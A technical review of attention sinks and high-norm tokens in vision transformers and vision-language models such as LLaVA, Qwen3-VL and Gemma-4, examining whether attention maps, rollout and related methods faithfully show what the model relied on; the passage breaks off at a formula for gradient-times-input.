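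To test whether the model was using the video in its last layers, Suharitdamrong and colleagues stopped all text tokens from attending to any video token from layer 31 onwards. Accuracy went from 42.24% to 42.31%, and was 42.52% when they also blocked the sound. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model was using something, but the information it needed had already passed to the question tokens in earlier layers. Attention in the last layers was therefore a misleading sign of where the answer came from.

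This result concerns language-model sinks in late layers, so it doesn't show that encoder sinks are also unimportant. Determining whether encoder sinks matter requires an experiment that removes them or keeps only them.

### Answering from the encoder sinks alone

Luo and colleagues ran such a test on 600 questions from five benchmarks. They asked GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, to rate how complex each image was and how far the question depended on the whole scene. They then sorted the questions into three groups:

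- Global questions had simple images.
- Local questions had complex images and asked about details.
- Mixed questions were all the rest.

For each question, the language model received either only the encoder sinks or only the other image tokens. It did well on global questions with only the sinks, but it did better on local questions without them. Luo and colleagues conclude that encoder sinks contain a summary that helps with questions that need an overview and interferes with questions that need detail.

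The first result is striking because three to five tokens replaced 576. But the global group is defined by the simplicity of the image, not by the question. Simple images include diagrams, and one question in the set gives the size of one angle and asks for another. A language model can sometimes guess such an answer without seeing the diagram. It would help to also test the model with no image and with four random ordinary tokens. If either score came close to the score with the sinks, less of the performance could be attributed to the sinks.

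If the sinks help with some questions, making them easier to use should improve the answers. Luo and colleagues therefore moved the encoder sinks to the front of the image, where all the other image tokens could attend to them. The gains across four models were small. Scores on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with pictures, rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points, while the average over four more general benchmarks rose by only 0.02 to 0.42 points.

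They also trained models with one connector for encoder sinks and another for the remaining tokens. These models weight the two groups according to the question. A model with three billion parameters gained the most, with its average score rising from 48.6 to 54.3. However, the ordinary version of that model scored lower on two of the four benchmarks than an ordinary model a sixth of its size, so its training may have gone badly. For LLaVA-7B, the average rose from 56.55 to at most 56.76. If encoder sinks hold information that LLaVA normally fails to use, answering the questions in these benchmarks hardly requires it.

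### Deleting the encoder sinks

In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion about the same model. They deleted the encoder sinks, the language-model sinks or both before passing the image to the language model. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores on four groups of benchmarks.

| Deleted | General | Reading text | Vision-centred | Hallucination | Average |
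|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| Language-model sinks | 58.6 | 37.0 | 54.4 | 61.3 | 52.7 |
| Encoder sinks | 58.7 | 37.2 | 53.8 | 61.1 | 52.8 |
| Both | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |

Deleting the sinks changed no score by more than 0.4 points. Deletion is a stronger test than masking the text tokens' attention to the sinks, because it also prevents other image tokens from attending to them. The result is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' finding that their test-time register left the average score of a related model unchanged.

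Fan and colleagues also found that they could remove about 40% of image tokens without any loss in performance. These include the sinks and a large group they call dead tokens, which look much the same in every image and attract little attention. Because so many tokens are redundant, deleting three to five would probably have little effect on average, even if those tokens did contain a summary.

They also argue that encoder sinks contain nothing specific to the image. They averaged the encoder sinks within each of 1,000 photographs, and the averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99 across images. Wang and colleagues had made the same argument about DINOv2, and it has the same flaw here, because vectors this similar can still differ by about 14% of their length.

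The word readouts also seem to conflict, because the two groups took them at different points in the language model. Fan and colleagues compared the encoder sinks with the model's vocabulary at the input, where the component that all the sinks share dominates the comparison. The closest entry was the fragment "igh", which has nothing to do with any image. Luo and colleagues first ran the tokens through every layer, which could bring out the smaller differences between them. The resulting words differed between cats and people, so the sinks can't be identical.

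Luo and colleagues' test suggests that encoder sinks can be enough to answer some questions, while the deletion experiments show that they aren't necessary for average performance. Both can be true if the ordinary tokens contain the same information, as they appear to in image encoders.

### A single token that does carry the image

In some models, by contrast, blocking one heavily attended token ruins the answers. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) studied Chameleon and Emu3, which were trained on images and text together from the start and can generate both. They turn an image into a series of discrete codes, without a CLIP-style encoder, and mark its end with an end-of-image token that doesn't correspond to any patch.

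Serra and colleagues blocked text tokens from attending either to the end-of-image token or to all the tokens of the image itself. They also ran the test on LLaVA-OneVision, a later relative of LLaVA-1.5 that has an end-of-image token too. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | Blocked | Questions (VQAv2) | Captions (COCO) | Captions (Flickr) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | nothing | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
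| Chameleon-7B | end-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Chameleon-7B | all image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | nothing | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Emu3 | end-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Emu3 | all image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | nothing | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | end-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
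| LLaVA-OneVision | all image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

In Chameleon, masking the end-of-image token harms performance more than masking the whole image, because that token has already collected the image information that the text tokens use. Emu3 shows the same pattern for captioning and ImageNet but not for question answering, which may depend more on details. LLaVA-OneVision hardly uses its end-of-image token and fails completely without the image tokens.

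To check what the token contains, Serra and colleagues copied its vector from the model's processing of a picture of one animal into its processing of a picture of another. Chameleon then favoured the copied animal in about 90% of cases and Emu3 in about 75%. The swap had no effect in LLaVA-OneVision. Because the copied information changed the answer in Chameleon and Emu3, the results for those models are much stronger evidence of storage than a probe can give.

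Chameleon also has tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little information about the image. In its middle and late layers, the last token of the image receives 66% to 86% of the attention that text gives to the image, far more than the end-of-image token. But when Serra and colleagues compared vectors from different pictures, those at the last image token barely grouped by the animal shown, while those at the end-of-image token clearly did. The end-of-image token, which is also heavily attended, therefore stores the image's content and the last image token apparently doesn't, so ranking the two by attention weight alone would put them in the wrong order.

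Encoder sinks in LLaVA may not store information in the same way. The end-of-image token always comes right after the image, so a model can easily learn to collect information there, whereas encoder sinks appear on different patches in different images. Reliance on a single token can also change with training. When Serra and colleagues fine-tuned a model with its end-of-image token masked, it learned to send the information through other tokens and recovered most of its performance.

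### Which disagreements are about definitions

The groups used different rules to decide which image tokens to call sinks.

| Source | Rule | What it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Score of at least 20 in the text sink's dimensions | Language-model sinks |
| Luo and colleagues | Norm above 100 in LLaVA's encoder | Encoder sinks |
| Fan and colleagues | Norm above 75 in CLIP's last layer, or a score of at least 20 | Both kinds, separately |
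| Zhang and colleagues | At least 100 times an equal share of the attention on the image, outside the object in question | Any heavily attended token |

Kang and colleagues found sinks dispensable, while Luo and colleagues found them useful. These results appear to conflict mostly because the two groups defined sinks differently and so tested different tokens. *When Sinks Help or Hurt* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also separates sinks that form in the encoder from those that form in the language model.

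Zhang and colleagues' rule is much stricter about attention, with a threshold of 100 times an equal share. An encoder sink in LLaVA-1.5 receives on average only about seven times as much attention as an ordinary token, though Zhang and colleagues measured at the layer where sinks were strongest. The tokens that meet their rule seem to depend mainly on the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same image encoder but different language models, and these tokens take 2% of the attention on the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B.

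Even so, the encoder may influence which tokens become language-model sinks. Fan and colleagues found that these tokens already resemble one another across images when they enter the language model, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The MLP in layer 2 then turns them towards the vector of the text sink. When Fan and colleagues skipped that MLP for these tokens, the tokens didn't turn towards that vector, but the average score stayed at 52.8, so LLaVA-1.5 evidently performs just as well when they don't become sinks.

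Luo and colleagues found that the language model in LLaVA-1.5 attends strongly to encoder sinks, but Fan and colleagues write that it largely disregards them. The two groups may have selected different tokens, because Fan and colleagues measured norms in CLIP's last layer and LLaVA takes its image tokens from the second-to-last layer. Measuring attention to both sets of tokens in the same run would show whether this explains the difference.

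The other disagreement is over whether any answers depend on encoder sinks. The deletion results make this unlikely for most questions, but averages over whole benchmarks could hide a loss on the few questions that need an overview of the scene. A better test would be to ask only those questions and compare accuracy after deleting the encoder sinks with accuracy after deleting the same number of ordinary tokens. If only deleting the sinks lowered accuracy, the model would be relying on something in them that it couldn't get from the rest of the image.

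## Do attention maps show what the model used?

Suppose a vision-language model answers a question about the colour of a dog's collar. For simplicity, assume the model has one attention head and the image has six patches. The table gives the head's attention weight on each patch, the norm of the patch's transformed value, and the norm of the patch's contribution, which is the product of the two.

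| Patch | Attention weight | Norm of transformed value | Norm of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Dog's head | 0.16 | 1.2 | 0.192 |
| Collar | 0.12 | 1.8 | 0.216 |
| Grass | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.080 |
| Fence | 0.07 | 0.9 | 0.063 |
| Tree | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.050 |

An attention map would show the sky about three times as bright as any other patch. Yet the sky contributes the least, about a ninth as much as the collar, which ranks third by attention.

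The effect of deleting the sky token depends on where its attention weight goes. If it is split among the other five patches in proportion to their existing weights, each of those weights doubles and the head's output nearly doubles. But if the head can also attend to a text sink with an equally short value vector, the weight may go there instead, and the output hardly changes.

Attention weights are this misleading mainly for sinks, and less so for most tokens. In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the norm of the transformed value typically lay between 0.78 and 1.22 times its average and, excluding special tokens and punctuation, had almost no correlation with the weight (−0.06). But in a German-to-English translation model, where the correct word pairs are known, the norms of the contributions identified the pairs more accurately than the weights did. *Attention Approximates Sparse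 Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that tokens that receive little attention in GPT-2 can have much longer value vectors than other tokens.

### When [CLS] takes little from the patches

For an image encoder, the usual map shows the attention of [CLS] in the last layer. Lappe and Giese point out that this map explains the output only under the patch integration assumption, that the summary of the image is an attention-weighted average of local patch features. They tested this on the four sizes of DINOv2 that have register tokens. In these models the attention output for [CLS] has two parts:

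$$o_{\mathrm{CLS}} = \sum_{i \in \mathrm{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \mathrm{registers}} a_j v_j$$

A map drawn over the image shows only the weights in the first sum. To find out how much that sum matters, Lappe and Giese computed the output from the patches alone, from the registers alone and from both together, for photographs from the COCO dataset. They compared the results with a measure called linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

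$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\mathrm{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

Each row of *X* is the vector for one image, so *XX*ᵀ is a table of how similar each image is to every other. CKA is 1 if *X* and *Y* give the same table up to scale. The calculation first subtracts the average vector, so anything identical in all images doesn't affect the result.

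In the small and base models, with 21 and 86 million parameters, [CLS] attends mostly to patches, and the patch part alone reproduces the similarities almost perfectly, so the patch integration assumption works well. In the large and giant models, with 300 million and 1.1 billion parameters, more of the attention goes to the registers, and the patch part matches the full output less and less well. In the giant model, the register part matches the full output better than the patch part does.

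Lappe and Giese got a similar result from a classification test. They trained a classifier on the full output, using one image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then tested it on only the patch part of the output for new images. The classifier did poorly for the two larger models. The patch tokens may still contain the class in some other form, but [CLS] doesn't get it from them in the last layer.

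The split of [CLS] attention between patches and registers also varies a lot between images. In the giant model, the patches receive most of the attention for some images and almost none for others. A map scaled to its own brightest patch looks equally convincing in both cases, so adding up the attention on the registers before reading the map helps tell them apart.

Lappe and Giese show one photograph for which the giant model's attention map has no stray bright spots. For this image, the patch part is almost perpendicular to the full output, with a cosine similarity of −0.0092. They conclude that the map does not show where the summary came from.

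The patches may still have affected the output despite that figure. Suppose the patch part is (1, 0) and the register part is (−1, 3). The full output is (0, 3), at right angles to the patch part. Without the patches it would have been (−1, 3), so the patches cancelled the register part's first component. A cosine between raw vectors can also depend heavily on values that all images share, which CKA removes. Lappe and Giese say that not all images show a mismatch this large, and their results over the whole dataset are the stronger evidence.

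These results seem to clash with those of Sun and colleagues, who replaced every register in the giant model with its average over many images and lost no accuracy on ImageNet. If the registers supply most of the output, fixing them should do damage. The likely explanation is that [CLS] also keeps its own vector from the layer before, which the comparison above leaves out:

$$x'_{\mathrm{CLS}} = x_{\mathrm{CLS}} + \sum_{i \in \mathrm{patches}} a_i f(x_i) + a_{\mathrm{CLS}} f(x_{\mathrm{CLS}})$$

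The first term, the old [CLS] vector, reaches the output through the skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its result. Lappe and Giese studied this term in the original DINOv2 models, which have no registers. In the three smaller models, the old vector and the patches both contribute substantially, and the [CLS] vector changes sharply in the last layer. In the giant model, the old vector is much longer than the patch part and already close to the final output, so the last layer makes only a small correction, and a map of its attention can explain only that correction. CKA again showed a poor match between the patch part and the full output in the larger models.

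All the information about the image must originally come from the patches, because the registers and [CLS] start out the same for every image. In the larger models, though, much of it reaches the summary before the last layer, so the last layer's attention map can't show which patches supplied it. Adding registers doesn't make the map faithful, and it removes the bright spots that would have alerted a reader to something odd.

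### Why matching the object's outline isn't enough

Researchers often judge an attention map by how well it covers the main object. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* describes such a test on 4,276 ImageNet pictures with hand-drawn outlines. Jiang and colleagues averaged the attention of [CLS] over the heads of the last layer, turned the map into a black-and-white mask, and compared the mask with the outlined object. Mean IoU is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels the mask correctly labels as object or background, and mAP measures how well the map ranks object pixels above background pixels.

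| Score | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with trained registers | DINOv2 with a test-time register | OpenCLIP | OpenCLIP with a test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU | 38.3 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Pixel accuracy | 87.6 | 91.4 | 87.6 | 76.0 | 74.2 |
| mAP | 80.6 | 79.0 | 81.1 | 79.2 | 82.1 |

Which DINOv2 map is best depends on which of the three scores is used. The version with trained registers has clean maps and the highest pixel accuracy, but the lowest mean IoU. Maps that mark a small part of each object and little else would produce this combination of scores. Adding a test-time register, which moves the high norms into an extra token without retraining, barely changes any of the scores.

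None of these scores measures faithfulness, because people draw the outlines without knowing what the model relied on. If a model recognises fishing boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and score badly. An edge detector with no connection to the model might still score well by tracing the boat. OpenCLIP's mean IoU rose by 5.3 points with a test-time register, but its accuracy at naming the object stayed almost the same.

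The same problem arises when a model makes a mistake. In Jiang and colleagues' LLaVA example, the cleaned map highlighted the wrong man. An outline test would count this as an error in the map, even if the model had confused the two men and the map correctly showed what it used.

### How much attention the sinks take

In a vision-language model, the map usually shows the attention from the question or answer to the image tokens inside the language model. Zhang and colleagues measured this attention in ten models from four families, using questions about small objects in large photographs from the V\* benchmark. Each question comes with a box around the object, and the box covers about 0.3% to 0.4% of the image tokens. They counted an image token as a sink if it was outside this box and received at least 100 times an equal share of the attention on the image.

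The table shows results for each model at the layer where sinks received the largest share of attention, excluding the first quarter of layers. The last two columns give the percentage of images in which the most-attended image token was inside the box, first at that layer and then at the best layer.

| Model | Sinks per image | Sinks' share of attention on the image | Top token in box, same layer | Top token in box, best layer |
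|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.9 | 66% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.9 | 73% | 0% | 82% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.7 | 12% | 0% | 75% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.5 | 24% | 14% | 62% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 1.0 | 8% | 0% | 69% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.4 | 2% | 5% | 76% |
| Pixtral-12B | 1.0 | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4.4 | 63% | 0% | 66% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.7 | 66% | 0% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2.6 | 81% | 0% | 24% |

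Seven of the ten models have strong sinks, though only one to five per image. The position of the brightest token also depends heavily on the layer. In Qwen3-VL-8B's map, it is never on the object in question at layer 30, but at the best layer it is on the object in four out of five images. Pixtral is the exception, because its one sink, at a fixed place in the grid, is the brightest token at every layer.

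### The same map for every question

The image tokens come before the question, so the question can change these maps only through the queries. If all the queries share a component that matches the key of one image token, that token will be bright for every question.

*SAGE* (Song and Yoo, 2026) gives an example with three prompts about a photograph that includes a menu board and a clock. In the middle layers, attention moved to the board for a question about the price of an espresso, moved to the clock for a question about the time, and spread out for a request to describe the photograph. In the early and final layers, nearly the same few regions were bright in the attention maps for all three prompts.

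To measure this, they took the 5% of image tokens with the most attention for each prompt and calculated how much these sets overlapped. The overlap was high in early and late layers and lower between them. The lowest overlap they found in LLaVA-1.5 was at layer 24, about three-quarters of the way through the seven-billion-parameter version. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang and colleagues compared the eight most-attended tokens under the real question and under an unrelated prompt. The overlap was lowest at layers 18 to 21 of 36, just past the middle. The relative depth at which overlap is lowest therefore seems to vary between models.

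The sinks account for much of this. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the question with a generic prompt, the late-layer sinks stayed largely the same, with an overlap of 73% to 92%. In the Qwen3-based models with strong sinks, these sinks appear near the middle of the network and last until the second-to-last layer.

Some heads also give most of their image attention to sinks and less than an equal share to the object, while others give under half to sinks and 10 to 30 times an equal share to the object. Averaging over every layer and head, as Jiang and colleagues did for LLaVA, therefore mixes maps that respond to the question with maps that don't.

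Even a map that changes with the question may not explain the answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that deep layers often focus on the right evidence even when the model answers wrongly. This is hard to reconcile with Song and Yoo's findings on late layers unless "deep" includes layers just past the middle. Either way, attention to the right place doesn't guarantee that the model uses what is there.

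Song and Yoo also changed the attention to see whether the answers would change. At layer 24 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, they added 5 to the attention scores of image tokens inside a chosen region and subtracted 2 from the scores of the rest. This multiplies the weight of a token inside the region, relative to one outside, by *e*⁷, or about 1,100. When a separate vision model chose the region, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 54.6% on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, and from 57.1% to 62.3% on GQA. Attention at this layer can therefore affect the answer.

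The control was a region of the same size made of random tokens. Accuracy fell only slightly, to 43.1% on TextVQA and 57.0% on GQA. Such a strong bias must have largely overwritten the model's own map at that layer, so the model can't have depended much on that map. The information may have reached the answer through other layers. An auditor who drew the map at layer 24, the most responsive layer by Song and Yoo's measure, would have been looking at a map the model barely needed.

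### Finding sinks by their keys

Earlier work used the size of a token's activations to find sinks. Zhang and colleagues tested six ways of finding them in the seven models with strong sinks. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen sink above a randomly chosen non-sink token, so random guessing scores 50%.

The norm of a token's vector identified sinks well in only some model families. Its AUC was at least 99% in Pixtral and the three models built on Qwen3, but 93% in Gemma-4-12B, 44% in Gemma-4-E4B and 25% in Gemma-4-E2B. The sinks in Gemma-4 have norms within a factor of two of the median at every depth, so a search for high-norm tokens would miss some image tokens that are strong sinks. Looking for short value vectors did even worse in the hardest case, with an AUC of 8%.

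What the sinks have in common is the direction of their keys. Let *k*ₛ be the key of the text sink and *k̄* the average key of the image tokens. Zhang and colleagues score image token *j* by

$$c_j = \frac{(k_j - \bar{k}) \cdot (k_s - \bar{k})}{\lVert k_j - \bar{k} \rVert \, \lVert k_s - \bar{k} \rVert}$$

and average the result over the heads that have their own keys. Subtracting *k̄* removes whatever all the image keys share. This centred similarity had an AUC of at least 99% in all seven models. Without the subtraction, the lowest figure was 94%.

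A high AUC can still leave many false positives when sinks are rare. Gemma-4-E2B has about 1,080 image tokens, so an AUC of 99% means around ten ordinary tokens rank above a typical sink. When Zhang and colleagues selected as many top-scoring tokens as the image had sinks, 99% of the selected tokens were sinks in Qwen3-VL-8B, but only 7% were in Gemma-4-E2B. The measure separates sinks from ordinary tokens in every family, but it doesn't reliably pick out individual sinks in Gemma-4.

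To test whether the direction causes the attention, they edited keys in the four models that have strong sinks and use full attention in every layer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, at the layer with the strongest sinks, removing the text sink's direction from the sinks' keys cut their share of the attention on the image from 68% to zero. Removing a random direction left it at 66%. They also gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, and across the four models these tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention on the image. This second result is less surprising, because a token with the same key should get nearly the same score.

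### Removing the sinks from the map

A gentler version of the edit works in every layer. Let *û* be a vector of length one in the direction of the text sink's key. For each image token with a centred similarity above 0.5, Zhang and colleagues changed the key to

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - (k_j \cdot \hat{u} - m)\, \hat{u}$$

where *m* is the median of *k* · *û* over the image tokens. If *û* is (1, 0) and *m* is 0.5, for example, a sink with the key (6, 1) gets the key (0.5, 1). It then attracts no more attention along *û* than a typical image token does. The queries and values stay the same. If more than 2% of the image tokens in a layer qualify, the method leaves that layer alone.

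The target is the median rather than zero because most of Pixtral's image keys point away from the text sink, so a key with no component along *û* still stands out among them. Setting that component to zero only halved the sink's share, from 49% to 25%, while moving it to the median reduced the share to 0%.

The table shows what the full edit did on V\* in the four models. The last column is the percentage of questions on which each model gave the same answer as before the edit.

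| Model | Largest share of one image token | Top token in box | Text sink's share of the question's attention | Accuracy | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% → 4% | 0% → 47% | 57% → 67% | 73% → 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24% → 5% | 0% → 41% | 54% → 68% | 73% → 73% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34% → 5% | 0% → 72% | 44% → 65% | 71% → 68% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 57% → 2% | 0% → 16% | 40% → 51% | 50% → 50% | 97% |

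The map changed a great deal, but the answers hardly changed. The attention that the sinks lost went to the text sink, as in the second way of deleting the sky token above, while attention on the object stayed the same. The object became the brightest spot only because the sinks had dimmed.

At the layer where the image sinks were strongest, they held 29% to 77% of the attention on the image, but their contribution was only 3% to 16% as long as the layer's whole output. Their value vectors were less than a tenth as long as the median image token's and pointed in much the same direction as the text sink's. So little else changed because moving weight from an image sink to the text sink replaces one small vector with a very similar one.

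This is good evidence that the brightest spots on these four models' raw maps don't show what the answers depend on. It doesn't establish that the rest of the map is faithful, because the experiment didn't test whether the answers depend on the tokens that become bright after the edit.

The edit can also reduce accuracy. Qwen3-VL-2B, which has only weak sinks, lost 7 points on V\* and 13 to 14 on HR-Bench, a set of questions about very large photographs. Zhang and colleagues traced the loss to layer 2, where moving some keys to the median created a new sink that received nearly 1,000 times an equal share of attention. Limiting the edit to the upper three-quarters of the layers restored accuracy on V\* to about its usual level.

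### Cropping where the map points

Zhang and colleagues also tried using the maps to improve answers. As the model writes out its reasoning, their software finds the first point, after at least 32 tokens, where the prediction of the next token is very uncertain. It then crops the most-attended window, a third of the image's width and a third of its height, from the original photograph and adds it to the reasoning as a second image. The map comes from two layers near the middle of the model, in a separate run. The run that writes the answer uses unedited keys, so any gain must come from the crop.

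In Qwen3-VL-8B, crops from the raw map missed the object in 78% of cases on V\*, compared with 10% for crops from the cleaned map. Each crop covers about a ninth of the image, so the raw map was not much better than choosing a crop at random. Cleaning the map also reduced the miss rate from 92% to 11% in Qwen3-VL-4B, from 87% to 62% in Pixtral and from 20% to 12% in InternVL3.5-8B. In the models without strong sinks, the raw map did as well as the cleaned map or slightly better.

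Cleaning the map improved the answers less than it improved the crops. On V\*, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 3.7 points with crops from the cleaned map and 2.1 with crops from the raw one, a difference of three questions out of 191. The gap was clearer on the 800 questions of HR-Bench 4K, where the gains were 4.1 and 0.8 points. Across all 28 model-benchmark pairs with both kinds of crop, the gains averaged 4.1 points with the cleaned map and 2.9 with the raw one. Crops that mostly missed their target still helped a little, so part of the gain may not depend on which part of the image is cropped.

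Like an outline, the box marks where the object is, not what the model used. The crop test therefore shows that cleaned maps locate relevant evidence better, which is useful, but it doesn't directly test faithfulness.

### The exception: Gemma-4

Gemma-4's image sinks appear only in its sliding-window layers, where the question's tokens can attend only to recent tokens and can't reach the text sink. In the seven or eight layers with full attention, no image token receives a large share of the attention.

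To test whether the image sinks stand in for the missing text, Zhang and colleagues shrank the image from about 1,080 tokens to 261, so that the whole prompt fitted inside the window. The image's share of the question's attention fell from 51–60% to 14–19%, while the share on the text before the image rose from zero to 37–49%. Attention on the strongest image token fell three- to fivefold.

This fits the idea of a substitute, with some reservations. Shrinking the image also makes it coarser, so the experiment changed two things at once. The attention spread over the earlier text instead of concentrating on the text sink. In two of the three models, the strongest image token kept about the same share of the attention on the image (37% before and 35% after in Gemma-4-E2B), so a map that shows only relative brightness would look about as distorted as before.

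At the layer where these sinks are strongest, the norm of their combined contribution is 1.00 to 1.20 times that of the whole attention output. It can exceed the output's norm because other contributions partly cancel it. Without this contribution, the output's cosine similarity to the original is 0.67 in Gemma-4-12B, 0.41 in E4B and 0.02 in E2B.

The key edit doesn't work well here. On V\*, the strongest image token lost only about two percentage points of its share, and the models gave the same answer on 78% to 96% of questions. Gemma-4-12B's output changed the most, but the same edit barely changed it on HR-Bench 4K. Zhang and colleagues haven't found out why.

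We therefore can't dismiss Gemma-4's bright tokens as we could the sky patch, though they may still be acting as a bias. Replacing their values with an average over many images, much as Sun and colleagues did with registers, would help show whether they are.

Reading the map from the full-attention layers avoids much of the problem. Crops from two of those layers, without any editing, contained the object in 84% of cases for Gemma-4-12B, 75% for E4B and 50% for E2B. Zhang and colleagues chose the layers partly by how well they performed on 60 of the V\* images, so these figures may be a little too high.

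### Hiding what the map highlights

If a map shows what an answer depends on, hiding the bright regions should change the answer more often than hiding random ones. *AnswerMap* (2026) describes such a test, mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B. The researchers divided each image into 64 cells, greyed out the eight with the most attention, and repeated questions the model had answered correctly. They took the attention values from the layer whose map had worked best on a sample of 200 images.

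On TextVQA, hiding the most-attended cells changed 18.8% of the answers, against 8.2% for random cells. On GQA, it changed 3.0%, less than the 4.5% for random cells. The top cells of a different map affected the answers much more. That map was made by showing the model one strip of the image at a time and asking whether the strip contained what the question was about. Hiding its top cells changed 53.4% of the answers on TextVQA and 22.4% on GQA.

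They also asked the model to point at objects and checked how bright the attention map was at the point it chose. On one set of descriptions, that point was brighter than a random cell only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the brightest token at Qwen3-VL-4B's best layer lay on the object in 82% of images. The difference may be because V\* questions are about tiny objects, whereas on a larger object the map could be bright at the edge and dark at the exact point the model names.

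The *AnswerMap* test used raw attention maps, and Qwen3-VL-4B has some of the strongest sinks of the ten models. Several of the eight hidden cells may have been sinks. If so, a cleaned map would do better. Running the deletion test on cleaned maps would show whether they are more faithful as well as better at finding objects.

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested the common belief that a sharply focused attention map indicates a reliable answer. Over 3,090 examples from LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, the correlation between focus and correctness was 0.001. Yet masking the 30% of patches with the most attention reduced accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points. Masking any 30% of an image would probably reduce accuracy, so this drop is evidence that attention shows what the model used only to the extent that it exceeds the drop from masking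 random patches.

Attention can pass this kind of test in the right conditions. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a model with a visual grounder, a component that selects regions of the image. The model scored 83.8% on V\*. Masking random regions lowered the score to 77.7%, but masking the same number of regions that the grounder's attention picked lowered it to 36.5%. V\* suits the test because each answer depends on one small object, and any model would struggle once that object is hidden. Even so, the grounder's attention must have found the object in many images, which the raw attention maps of several ordinary models rarely do.

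## Saliency scores, patch labels and learned features

Besides attention maps, researchers explain image tokens with gradients, words read from the tokens, and features from sparse autoencoders. High-norm tokens distort these methods in different ways because some use attention weights, some use the size of a vector, and some use neither.

The meaning of a score also depends on where in the model a method computes it. At the start of the encoder, each token describes its own patch, so a score refers to a known part of the image. Many methods for vision-language models instead score the image tokens that enter the language model, after the encoder has mixed information between patches. A high score there can show that a token mattered without showing that its patch did.

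### Attention rollout

An attention map from one layer misses whatever reached a token in earlier layers. Attention rollout tries to fix this by multiplying the attention matrices of all the layers together. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$R_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I)\,R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

*A*ₗ is the attention matrix of layer ℓ, averaged over heads, and the identity matrix *I* represents the skip connection. The map is the [CLS] row of the final matrix.

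Suppose an encoder has two layers and three tokens: [CLS], a high-norm token on the background, and an object token. In the first layer, [CLS] gives 0.4 of its attention to itself and 0.3 to each of the others. The background token gives 0.8 to the object and 0.1 each to [CLS] and itself, and the object attends only to itself. In the second layer, [CLS] gives 0.6 to the background token and 0.2 each to the object and itself. A map of the last layer's attention from [CLS] shows the background three times as bright as the object. Rollout gives the background 0.255 and the object 0.31.

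If the background token had stored information about the object, this is an improvement, because it credits the source of that information. If the token is an empty sink, it passed no information on, and the object is credited with influence it didn't have through that token. Rollout can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't use value vectors. The fixed factor of ½ also suits high-norm tokens poorly. It assumes that a token's old vector and its attention update matter equally, but a high-norm token's own vector is far longer than most updates to it.

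Rollout has a worse problem in a language model, where the first text token can attend only to itself and so keeps all the credit it receives. If every other token puts 60% of its attention on the first, each layer moves 30% of the remaining credit there. After 24 layers, only 0.7²⁴ of the credit, about 0.02%, is left for all the other tokens, including the image tokens.

This may be why rollout did so badly in the comparison in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). For nouns, rollout's maps overlapped with the named objects by only 5.74%. For words like "is" and "the", which refer to nothing in the image, the maps were correctly dark over 96.5% of it. A method that leaves nearly the whole image dark for every word would get similar scores.

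Rollout can do well in a pure image encoder. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used a deletion test, which hides the highest-scoring patches first and tracks how much of the model's confidence remains, so lower scores are better. On ViT-Tiny, a very small vision transformer, rollout scored 0.221, compared with 0.480 for a random order. In a follow-up run, rollout scored 0.211 and attention from the last layer alone scored 0.367, so the earlier layers evidently added useful information. These results may not hold for encoders with strong outliers.

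### Gradients and layer normalisation

Gradient times input multiplies each entry of a token's vector by the gradient of the output *y* with respect to that entry, and adds up the products:

$$s(x) = x \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \sum_k x_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_k}$$

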